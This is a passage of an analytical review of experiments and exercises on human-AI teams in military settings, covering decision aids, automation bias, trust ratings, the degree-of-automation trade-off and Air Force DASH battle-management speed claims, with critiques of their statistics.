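In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore (2025) tested a decision aid on 28 US Army soldiers in seven-person vehicle crews like those Huang and colleagues described. The soldiers formed two teams of 14, and each team fought ten simulated missions over five days. In half of the missions, the aid alerted soldiers when they might switch tasks or when the commander might order a set manoeuvre, and it let them reassign tasks among themselves. The gunners also had a system that highlighted enemy forces, but the experiment did not test its effect.

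After every mission the soldiers completed NASA-TLX without its performance item. Mullins and Fiore combined these ratings with the duration of the mission into a score called cognitive efficiency:

cognitive efficiency = standardized performance − standardized workload

Standardizing expresses both results in standard deviations, so minutes and questionnaire points can go into one formula. With the aid, efficiency rose by 0.54, a clear improvement on the composite, but Mullins and Fiore do not report the two components separately. Suppose one standard deviation is four minutes of mission time or 15 points of workload. A rise of half a unit could then mean that a team finished two minutes sooner with the same workload, took just as long but reported 7.5 points less workload, or finished four minutes sooner but reported 7.5 points more. A commander would want to know which had happened, particularly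 before a long operation.

The differences between roles are easier to interpret. Everyone in a team had the same mission time, so any difference between teammates' efficiency scores on a mission must have come from their workload ratings. Drivers scored 0.54 higher than gunners, which means they reported less workload. The aid's effect on efficiency was 0.47 lower for commanders than for the others, so their workload ratings must have improved less than everyone else's, or even become worse. Mullins and Fiore suggest that commanders had to evaluate the aid's suggestions before passing them on. They argue that the aid should be judged by the whole team's results, which is reasonable, but a commander with too much to check can also slow the team down.

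The aid appeared to help one team much more than the other. Average efficiency rose from −0.70 to 0.00 in the team whose members knew each other less well, and from −0.27 to −0.07 in the other. Mullins and Fiore think the aid made up for the lack of familiarity. With only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well. The sample is also smaller than the 280 workload ratings suggest, because the 28 soldiers who gave them shared only 20 missions.

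Microphones recorded the soldiers' speech. With the aid, the soldiers used more words that suggest reflection, such as "think", and their tone was more positive. Mullins and Fiore counted words about perception, as in "they are on your left", as a possible sign of situation awareness. They found no significant change. The count is a weak substitute for probe questions, since soldiers who can all see an enemy on their displays have less reason to mention it.

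### Pilots who share control with an AI

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a pilot study in which participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, struck ground targets, refuelled in the air and avoided missile defences. In one mode they had no assistance. In another they could switch on a simplified autopilot that controlled altitude and heading. In the third, an AI agent recommended when it should take over, and participants could accept or refuse.

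| Mean result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Time in minutes | 10.44 | 10.50 | 9.25 |
| NASA-TLX (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.00 | 4.37 |
| Perceived complexity, from SART (out of 20) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

Nearly every measure improved, but the ordinary autopilot accounts for about 17 of the 24 percentage points gained in overall performance and for most of the reduction in missed strikes. An evaluator who compared the AI only with unassisted flight would credit it with gains that the autopilot alone had produced. The autopilot cut missed strikes by more than half but left time practically unchanged, and only the AI mode was faster.

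The differences between the autopilot and AI modes are too small to support strong conclusions. Most of the means are multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight flights in each mode. If so, and if each flight had three targets, the missed strikes in the three modes would number 8, 3 and 2 out of 24, and the AI mode would have only one fewer miss than the autopilot. Paul and colleagues also list the flights in a fixed order, with the AI mode last in both rounds. The mission scenario changed only in details such as coordinates and call signs, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

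The SART result is also ambiguous. Pilots rated the situation as less complex, which may mean that they understood it better or that they had stopped attending to parts of it that the AI was handling. Probe questions could distinguish between the two. So could planted errors in the AI's recommendations, because a pilot who had lost track of the flight would be more likely to accept a bad takeover.

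### Learned advisers, robot swarms and a language model

With a learned model, experimenters no longer choose each mistake in advance. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) trained two advisers for a naval game by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Every minute, one adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player had five aircraft, 30 seconds for each decision and at most seven minutes per game. Twenty-six video game players each completed six games.

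Neither adviser was perfect. The defence adviser sent aircraft out immediately and in batches, but players tended to score higher if they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of the attack had less effect on the score. After a bad result, players often departed from the attack adviser's early timing by delaying their attack and kept their defensive strategy, although changing their defence would have helped more.

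This makes reliance harder to measure. In a friend-or-foe task each recommendation is right or wrong, but a player in this game sees one score after a series of linked decisions. After a loss, a player could override the attack adviser more often, which would look like healthy scepticism even if the player had blamed the wrong adviser. To score such overrides, a tester would have to replay the game from each decision and estimate what the alternative would have achieved.

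The experiment also recorded decision time, trust and mental demand, but Parakh and Feigh base their analysis on actions and final scores. Even with the other results, reliance on good and bad advisers would be hard to compare, because the poorly trained advisers appeared only in the easy games and the fully trained ones only in the medium and hard games. Any difference in reliance could therefore come from the difficulty of the games.

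*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) allows a clearer comparison of awareness and performance. In the experiment, 31 people helped 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots followed a rule-based search method and could not detect certain hazards. Participants received messages about these hazards, marked the dangerous areas on a tablet and could swipe to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. The experimenters measured situation awareness with SAGAT questions during pauses in the task and with SART afterwards. They measured performance mainly by how close the centre of the group of working robots was to the target.

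SAGAT scores correlated with performance and with SART scores, although most earlier studies found no significant link between the two awareness measures. Perception and projection mattered most for performance. Over repeated attempts, performance improved while awareness stayed stable, probably because participants got better at using the controls but not at reading the situation. Measures that correlate across people may therefore not change together over time, and a trainer who tracked only SAGAT scores would have missed the improvement.

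*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports raw NASA-TLX workload ratings from four Brazilian Air Force image analysts who produced a standard report, the REMIR, by hand. The ratings are a baseline for a later comparison with AI-assisted work. Four people will be too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the aid made no difference and each analyst was equally likely to rate either task as easier, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four rated the aided task as easier.

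### Switching answers after AI advice

Survey experiments can reach far larger samples because they describe an aid instead of providing a working one. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) showed ten pictures of aircraft to each of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could switch their answer. The survey described the source as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong under every description.

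Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

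A switch may replace a wrong answer with a right one, so it is not necessarily a mistake. It is also unclear how well many participants could identify aircraft on their own. In practice, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, even though they had no time limit and the features were in full view.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that background and task confidence influence how people respond to advice, but it cannot show how often a trained crew would accept an AI's errors. A radar operator has practised the identification task, can check another sensor or call a colleague, and learns over weeks where the aid tends to fail. The operator also has other tasks and may be tired or under fire. Some of these differences should reduce over-reliance and others increase it, so the survey's rate could be too high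 or too low for a real crew.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Mean trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
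| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted probability of following wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows differ mainly in their denominators. About half of the recommendations were wrong, so the share of wrong recommendations that people followed is about twice the share of all rounds in which they followed a wrong one. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong recommendations less than half as often.

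Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The difference remains after adjustment for practice accuracy, AI background, trust, age and sex. But the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the public sample came from nine countries. Five practice pictures are also a rough measure of skill, so the cadets may have been better at the task than their practice scores showed. That would have given them more reason to keep their first answers, regardless of any training in AI.

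The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), while the young people in the public sample switched at nearly the same rate whatever the description. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's descriptive statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the label was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, so believing it could not help them identify aircraft.

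The study's figures for under-reliance are less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that cadets were no less averse to algorithms than the public. But only about half of the recommendations were correct, so these figures would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds in which someone had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The number of rounds analyzed also matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed with the participant. If so, the similar percentages are weak evidence about whether either group resists good advice.

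### Whether trust ratings predict reliance

Asking operators to rate their trust in an aid is much easier than recording and scoring each of their decisions. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tested how well such ratings match behaviour. They analysed results from 28 people, 11 with military experience. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four simulated drones and two with eight, to find 20 tornado survivors and deliver supplies. The system suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good ones and poor ones that might lead a drone through smoke or out of the search area.

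Participants could accept or reject a set of suggestions unread, or look at the proposed paths before deciding. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, whenever it changed or the screen prompted them. Hartzler and colleagues compared each response with the participant's latest rating. People who reported more trust more often accepted suggestions unread, so the ratings predicted reliance to some extent.

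The association was modest, however, and the analysis treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent. A few habitually suspicious participants who gave low ratings and rejected everything could account for much of it. The ratings would then identify suspicious people but not predict when any one person would start or stop relying on the aid. Comparing each participant's behaviour at times of high and low trust would test this explanation.

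Participants looked at 81 percent of the suggestion sets before responding. After looking, they accepted good suggestions significantly more often than poor ones, so they could evidently tell them apart, but checking did not prevent every error. They accepted good suggestions more than twice as often in missions that began with good suggestions as in missions that began with poor ones. The average trust ratings in the opening phase differed much less, at 2.98 and 2.66. A tester who saw only those ratings would probably have underestimated the difference in behaviour.

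Trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with mission performance. Doubling the number of drones from four to eight and roughly doubling the search area reduced the share of survivors found from 91 to 83 percent, but did not change trust ratings or responses to suggestions. The share of survivors who received supplies and the share who died did not change significantly. Total interactions rose from about 34 to 43 per mission, but participants interacted with each drone less often.

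NASA-TLX ratings rose from 50.6 to 57.3, just short of statistical significance. The test appears to have compared the missions as though different people had flown them. Because the same people flew both kinds, comparing each person's own ratings would probably have been more sensitive, and the increase in workload may well be real. Its cause is less clear because participants with eight drones also had to search a larger area for the same 20 survivors.

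General attitudes to AI predict reliance less well than ratings of a particular aid. The cadets and the public had nearly the same average trust in AI, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Individual trust scores also did not predict this error in the regression by Kahn and colleagues. In the larger survey's raw data, people with more trust in AI tended to switch more often. But the coefficient for attitudes towards AI is negative in the regression models, which include other factors, so the direction of the relationship is uncertain.

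*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that, in a civilian diagnosis task, people who believed more was at stake took longer over AI-assisted decisions but rated their trust in the AI about the same as others did. In the low-stakes group, longer decisions were associated with lower odds of adopting right advice (odds ratio 0.58) and higher odds of resisting wrong advice (odds ratio 3.09). In the high-stakes group, the association with resisting wrong advice practically disappeared. These results give testers a reason not to treat slow decisions as evidence of careful checking, since people may also take longer because a case is hard or because they are anxious.

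A questionnaire about AI in general may help explain why someone volunteers to use an aid. Testers would learn more about whether an operator will check a particular recommendation by asking about that aid during the task, and more still by recording what the operator does. None of these experiments supports using a trust score to estimate how many errors a crew will catch.

### Frequent errors, short sessions and borrowed operators

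The advice in these experiments failed far more often than a fielded aid should. It was wrong in three of eight missions for Mercado and colleagues, in half of the survey rounds, and for half of each drone mission. Experimenters make failures this frequent so that participants encounter them within a session. The drone system presented between seven and eight sets of suggestions per mission. If only one set in 100 had been poor, a participant would have needed about 13 missions on average to encounter one, more than would fit in the two-hour session.

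Such frequent failures, like planted errors, make operators more wary. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when it came from consistently accurate systems than when it came from systems whose accuracy varied. These experiments therefore probably underestimate over-reliance on a good aid. They may also overestimate the time and effort operators will spend checking it.

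Most sessions were also short. The cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, and the six rounds of the naval game took at most 42 minutes in total. The improvement in the swarm experiment suggests that operators in such sessions are still learning the controls, and they have little time to become bored or tired. Mullins and Fiore studied soldiers who worked with their system over five days, which is better but still brief compared with a deployment.

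Students and volunteers may also respond differently from serving operators. Cadets are closer to the intended users than the general public, though they have not yet commanded in combat. Hartzler and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between participants with and without drone-flying experience, but only five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

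Small samples are a particular problem for findings of no change. If 28 people each work under both conditions, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is at least a little over half the standard deviation of the individual changes. Workload may therefore have increased enough for operators to notice over a full shift, even if the experiment found no change.

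### Which measures changed together

In the table, "together" means the measures changed in the same comparison or correlated across people, and "flat" means the experimenters detected no significant change. The flight simulator results are means without a significance test.

| Experiment | Together | Apart | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues, imperfect targeting aids | — | Decisions were faster when the aid was right, but less accurate when it was wrong | — |
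| Mercado and colleagues, more transparent agent | Performance and trust rose | — | Workload, response time |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, more transparent robot | Awareness and trust changed | — | Workload |
| Hartzler and colleagues, trust in suggestions | Trust ratings and acceptance of unread advice | Trust ratings did not track mission performance | — |
| Hartzler and colleagues, more drones and a larger area | — | Fewer survivors found, but no change in the share supplied | Trust, responses to advice, deaths; workload rose by 6.7 points, just short of significance |
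| Mullins and Fiore, crew decision aid | Composite of workload and mission time improved, with more reflective language and a more positive tone | Commanders benefited less than drivers and gunners | Words about perception |
| Paul and colleagues, flight assistance | Performance rose as workload fell | The autopilot reduced missed strikes without saving time | — |
| Wattearachchi and colleagues, swarm control | SAGAT, SART and performance correlated | Performance improved with practice while awareness stayed stable | — |
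| Kahn and colleagues, cadets and public | — | Cadets followed less wrong advice despite similar trust in AI | — |

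## Pooled experiments on what automation trades for lower workload

Most of the experiments above were too small for a flat workload rating to rule out a real change. Pooling many experiments reduces that problem. The best-known pooled analysis in this field tested the prediction that as automation takes over more of a task, people perform better and report less workload while it works, but they lose track of the situation and cope worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. If the effect is real, a tester who chooses between two aids on workload alone will tend to pick the one whose failures do more damage.

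### Degree of automation

Testing the prediction requires comparing how much different aids automate. The prediction's proponents divide a task into four stages. For an air-defence crew, software might gather information by filtering radar returns, analyse it by labelling a track as hostile, choose an action by recommending which track to engage, or carry the action out by launching an interceptor. Software can also do more or less of the work within a stage. When choosing an action, it might list several options, propose one, act unless the operator vetoes it, or act without asking. The degree of automation combines the stage the software reaches with how much it does at that stage.

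This gives only a partial ranking. An aid ranks higher if it does more at the same stage, or as much at a later stage. Software that labels every track automatically can't be ranked against software that only offers a tentative list of targets, because the first does more at an earlier stage and the second reaches a later one. The ranking also has no units, so a tester who knows that awareness falls as automation increases can look for that drop but can't predict how many probe questions a crew will miss.

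### Eighteen experiments, mostly on students

Wickens and colleagues rely on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and one was the targeting study by Rovira and colleagues. The participants were students in 14 of the experiments.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They treated results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. If an experiment compared working by hand, with labels and with recommendations, and only the recommendations made a significant difference, the results would rank 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and tau would be 0.82. The analysts averaged these correlations,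 weighting each experiment equally.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 unchanged |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |
| Secondary task while automation worked | 8 | 0.29 | 3 better, 5 unchanged |
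| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 unchanged |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 2 higher, 4 unchanged |

The average effects are all in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but only the improvement in routine performance is well established. The analysts used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, no other effect would pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Lower workload, the benefit people most readily assume, has the weakest support. Its published p-value is 0.056, but the published t statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11.

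The coding kept only the order of the results, so the analysis cannot show how much awareness a crew loses for a given reduction in workload. The awareness outcome also combines SAGAT and SART scores with errors such as following wrong advice, which a tester would otherwise count as over-reliance. "Failure" on the main task meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the job by hand. An aid that mislabels a track and keeps running without signaling a fault poses a different problem, because the crew first has to notice the error.

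The most influential result comes from six experiments comparing aids that only gathered or analysed information with aids that also helped to choose or carry out an action. In these experiments, the degree of automation correlated more strongly with both routine performance (0.68) and performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The analysts' explanation is that people who still choose the action themselves stay aware enough to take over when the automation fails. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. The evidence is too thin to support a design rule, but it is a good reason to test both kinds of aid.

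An experiment with pilots fits this explanation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the system was fully automated.

### Licensed crews in a simulated control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews used a computerized procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system at one of four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. During the scenarios, a relief valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the expected effects on workload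 and on handling the failure did not appear.

The result matters because professionals know their plant and have routines for checking it, which students in a two-hour session lack. Jamieson and Skraaning had also argued more generally that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that laboratory data therefore predict performance in them poorly.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed but the procedure system did not. The lumberjack prediction concerns what happens when automated help is wrong or missing, and a system that helps crews manage faults could well improve their handling of a stuck valve. The objection is strong but doesn't settle the matter, because the stuck valve still prevented the automated procedure from going on to its next step, and crews in service will often face equipment failures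 like this while the software works as designed.

They also objected to the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with experts' judgements. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the measure captures general knowledge of the plant as well as awareness of its current state. This criticism is fair and greatly weakens the finding that awareness rose. But the 2014 meta-analysis has a similar problem, since it treated following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness.

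Another objection is that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. It also had only eight crews. With eight, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is at least about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes. Operators also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which Wickens and colleagues think deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), after adding data from two more scenarios and again finding no effect of automation on response time or task performance.

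The evidence so far is consistent with both views. The trade-off may exist among professionals but be too small to detect with eight crews, or it may depend on inexperience. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would need professional operators in a realistic simulator, with other tasks competing for their attention, and at least two aids, one for analysing information and one for choosing an action. It would measure speed, accuracy and workload while the aid worked, and test operators' awareness of current conditions before anything went wrong. The aid would then fail, by stopping in some runs and giving wrong advice in others. Separate runs would include a fault in the underlying equipment.

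The lumberjack hypothesis predicts that crews will perform better with the more automated aid in routine work and worse when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning would be right to doubt this if the loss under failure were reliably smaller than the smallest loss operators would care about. Experimenters would have to set that threshold before the study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation, a study would need about 34 crews, each working with both aids. Licensed crews are scarce, which probably explains why nobody has settled the question.

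### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to compare people working with AI to people or AI working alone. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

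The result depended heavily on which of them was better. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (−0.54). One of the pooled studies gives a clear example, because it used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
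| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered in most of the systems they pooled, because a human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of them. The losses came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (−0.27), as a gunner does when he accepts or rejects a label. The average effect for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, was positive (0.19) but not distinguishable from zero.

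These AI systems are now far out of date, but a newer analysis found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers on generative AI and extract their results, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). These results do not suggest that the loss is disappearing as AI improves, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

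The first figure means that, if scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with AI outperforms a randomly chosen person without it about 65 percent of the time. This figure may be somewhat high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation across studies, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

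If the rules require a human decision, the AI cannot be used alone, so a military tester mainly needs to know how much better operators perform with the AI than without it. The comparison with the AI alone still shows how much human review lowers average accuracy, a loss a commander may accept if reviewers catch rare but disastrous errors. The newer analysis covers only generative aids, so a conventional target classifier has more in common with the systems pooled in 2024.

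### Time, workload and awareness in pooled results

Neither analysis reports a separate estimate for decision time. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues reversed the sign of completion times so that faster counted as better, then pooled them with accuracy and quality. A team that became half a standard deviation faster and half a standard deviation less accurate would contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero, as if the team had not changed. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that standardizing does not make gains in speed and accuracy equivalent in practice. They pooled only measures of task performance, so the paper has no pooled estimate for workload or situation awareness either. In their 2024 analysis, they had already urged researchers to report completion time and the consequences of different kinds of error.

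*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), which pooled driving studies, found that when drivers turned to other tasks, their awareness was worse with either system than in manual driving. Drivers of highly automated cars are free to do other tasks, whereas those using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road. A military crew may likewise lose awareness if it uses the time an aid frees up for other work, and a trial that gives the crew no other work would miss this. On workload, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings for partly automated cars, with some studies reporting much the same workload as in manual driving. Testers therefore have to measure whether an aid lowers workload, even when it plainly does part of the job.

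### One failure in 50 trials

In an example with invented figures, an air-defence crew makes one identification in each of 50 trials, and the aid fails in one of them. One version of the aid only organizes the sensor data, while the other recommends an answer.

| | No aid | Aid that organizes data | Aid that recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the aid works | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Correct when the aid fails | — | 80% | 30% |
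| Correct over all 50 trials | 90% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Seconds per decision when the aid works | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Seconds per decision when the aid fails | — | 50 | 90 |
| Seconds per decision over all 50 trials | 40 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| Workload rating after the session | 60 | 52 | 40 |

If the tester runs only the 49 trials in which the aid works, the recommending aid performs best on accuracy, time and workload, with no sign of a drawback. Adding the trial in which it fails hardly changes the averages, and the recommending aid still ranks first on all of them, although its crews get only 30 percent of decisions right when it fails. That low accuracy is visible only if the tester reports the failure trials separately.

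Which aid is better depends on how much harm an error does when the aid has failed. Over 50 trials, the crew with the recommending aid makes an average of 0.98 errors while the aid works and 0.7 when it fails. With the aid that only organizes data, the crew makes 2.94 and 0.2. The recommending aid is better if all errors are equally harmful, but the other is better if an error during a failure does more than about four times as much harm as one made while the aid works. That could easily happen if the aid fails under jamming, when friendly aircraft also can't identify themselves.

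At an average rate of one failure in 50 decisions, a session of 20 has a 67 percent chance of containing none, so testers have to plant one. Slides hosted by NASA describe the harm as greatest at the first failure. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* suggests that a classification of failure types could help testers identify hazards. It could also help them choose which failure to plant. Because each crew can experience a first failure only once, testing two aids on 20 crews each would take 40 crews. If each crew met a single failure late in an otherwise faultless session, the invented figures imply that about 16 of the 20 would decide correctly with the aid that organizes data and about 6 of the 20 with the one that recommends.

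## Command-post exercises and the claim of faster decisions

Officials who run military planning exercises publish figures for decision time more readily than for any other measure of a human-AI team. In a command-post exercise, a headquarters staff works through a simulated battle while few or no real forces move. The staff are usually trained operators, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments. But the results reach the public mainly through press releases and interviews, in which officials seldom explain how many decisions they timed or when they stopped timing each one.

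### DASH 1: a team that decided seven times faster

The US Air Force has run one series of such exercises since 2025, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and one Air Force unit write AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. Each of the three 2025 events dealt with a single decision. The Air Force takes these decisions from a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. For example, battle managers decide whether an object should become a target, then which weapon suits it, then what supporting actions the attack needs.

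*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the Air Force's official account of DASH 1, held in April 2025. US and Canadian battle managers first handled a combat scenario with their existing tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge, said the human-machine team's average decision time fell seven-fold, but he did not give the times. He added that the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

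Only the seven-fold figure describes people and software deciding together, because the counts of dilemmas and solutions describe the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* did not make this distinction and credited the tools with doubling the number of dilemmas that humans could address.

The seven-fold figure is still the most useful number in the series, because it compares staff work with and without the software. Its main weakness is that everyone worked by hand first, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of scenario. Having half the crews start with the software would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

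If the remark that errors were "on par" means that the same share of answers was wrong, three times as many valid solutions come with three times as many invalid ones. A staff that used to write eight valid plans and two invalid ones would now receive 24 valid and six invalid, and someone would have to check the plans to find the invalid ones.

### DASH 2: one experiment, several speed-ups

In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to choosing the best available weapon for a target. The official results appear in U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, published under the Defense Department's new name. The tools took under ten seconds to make a recommendation, and they came up with 30 times as many options as people working without them. Officials and participants also gave reporters other figures, which imply very different speed-ups:

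| Who supplied the figures | Machine | People | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team by then | Not given | Not given | 16 times |
| An airman's estimate of the unaided time, set against the official machine time | Under 10 seconds | About 10 minutes | More than 60 times |
| Major General Robert Claude, the team's Space Force representative | 8 seconds for 10 plans | 16 minutes for 3 plans | 120 times |
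| A reporter's calculation from Claude's figures, per plan | 0.8 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 400 times |

Ohlund's figure and the airman's come from DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of the event. The 400-fold figure is from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every extra plan as time saved, although a commander usually carries out only one plan against a given target. By Claude's figures, a set of options arrived 120 times as fast. Ohlund described his figure as the speed of the machines' recommendations, so it probably leaves out the operator's time too.

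The number of options is just as hard to interpret. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. With three minutes for each problem, an operator would have 0.6 seconds to consider each option. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager would read only the top few. The important figure is therefore how many of those were sound, but neither Ohlund nor the department gave it. They did say that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent, but nobody tested the fixed software.

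Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, accepts that AI can speed up planning but warns against relying too heavily on numbers, citing US officials' use of the enemy "body count" to judge progress in Vietnam. Counting generated options carries a similar risk, since a programmer can raise the count without giving the commander a better choice.

Claude gave a more cautious account than the press release when he spoke to reporters in September 2025. He said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon under cloudy skies. The tool missed a constraint but did not invent the weapon or the target, so this is not a hallucination in the usual sense, despite the headline. A reviewer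 can easily miss the error too, because the plan looks complete and only someone who knows the weapon's sensor and has checked the weather would see the flaw. Claude thought that two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks.

His account does not necessarily contradict the official claim that the software was as accurate as people, since people may have made just as many mistakes. But checking the plans for flaws of this kind would reduce the time saved. If a battle manager needed two minutes per plan, checking all ten machine plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the staff took to write three of its own. Checking only the top three would take six minutes, reducing the speed-up from 120 times to about 2.6. If the staff's three plans needed the same check, they would take 22 minutes in total, and the speed-up would be about 3.6 times.

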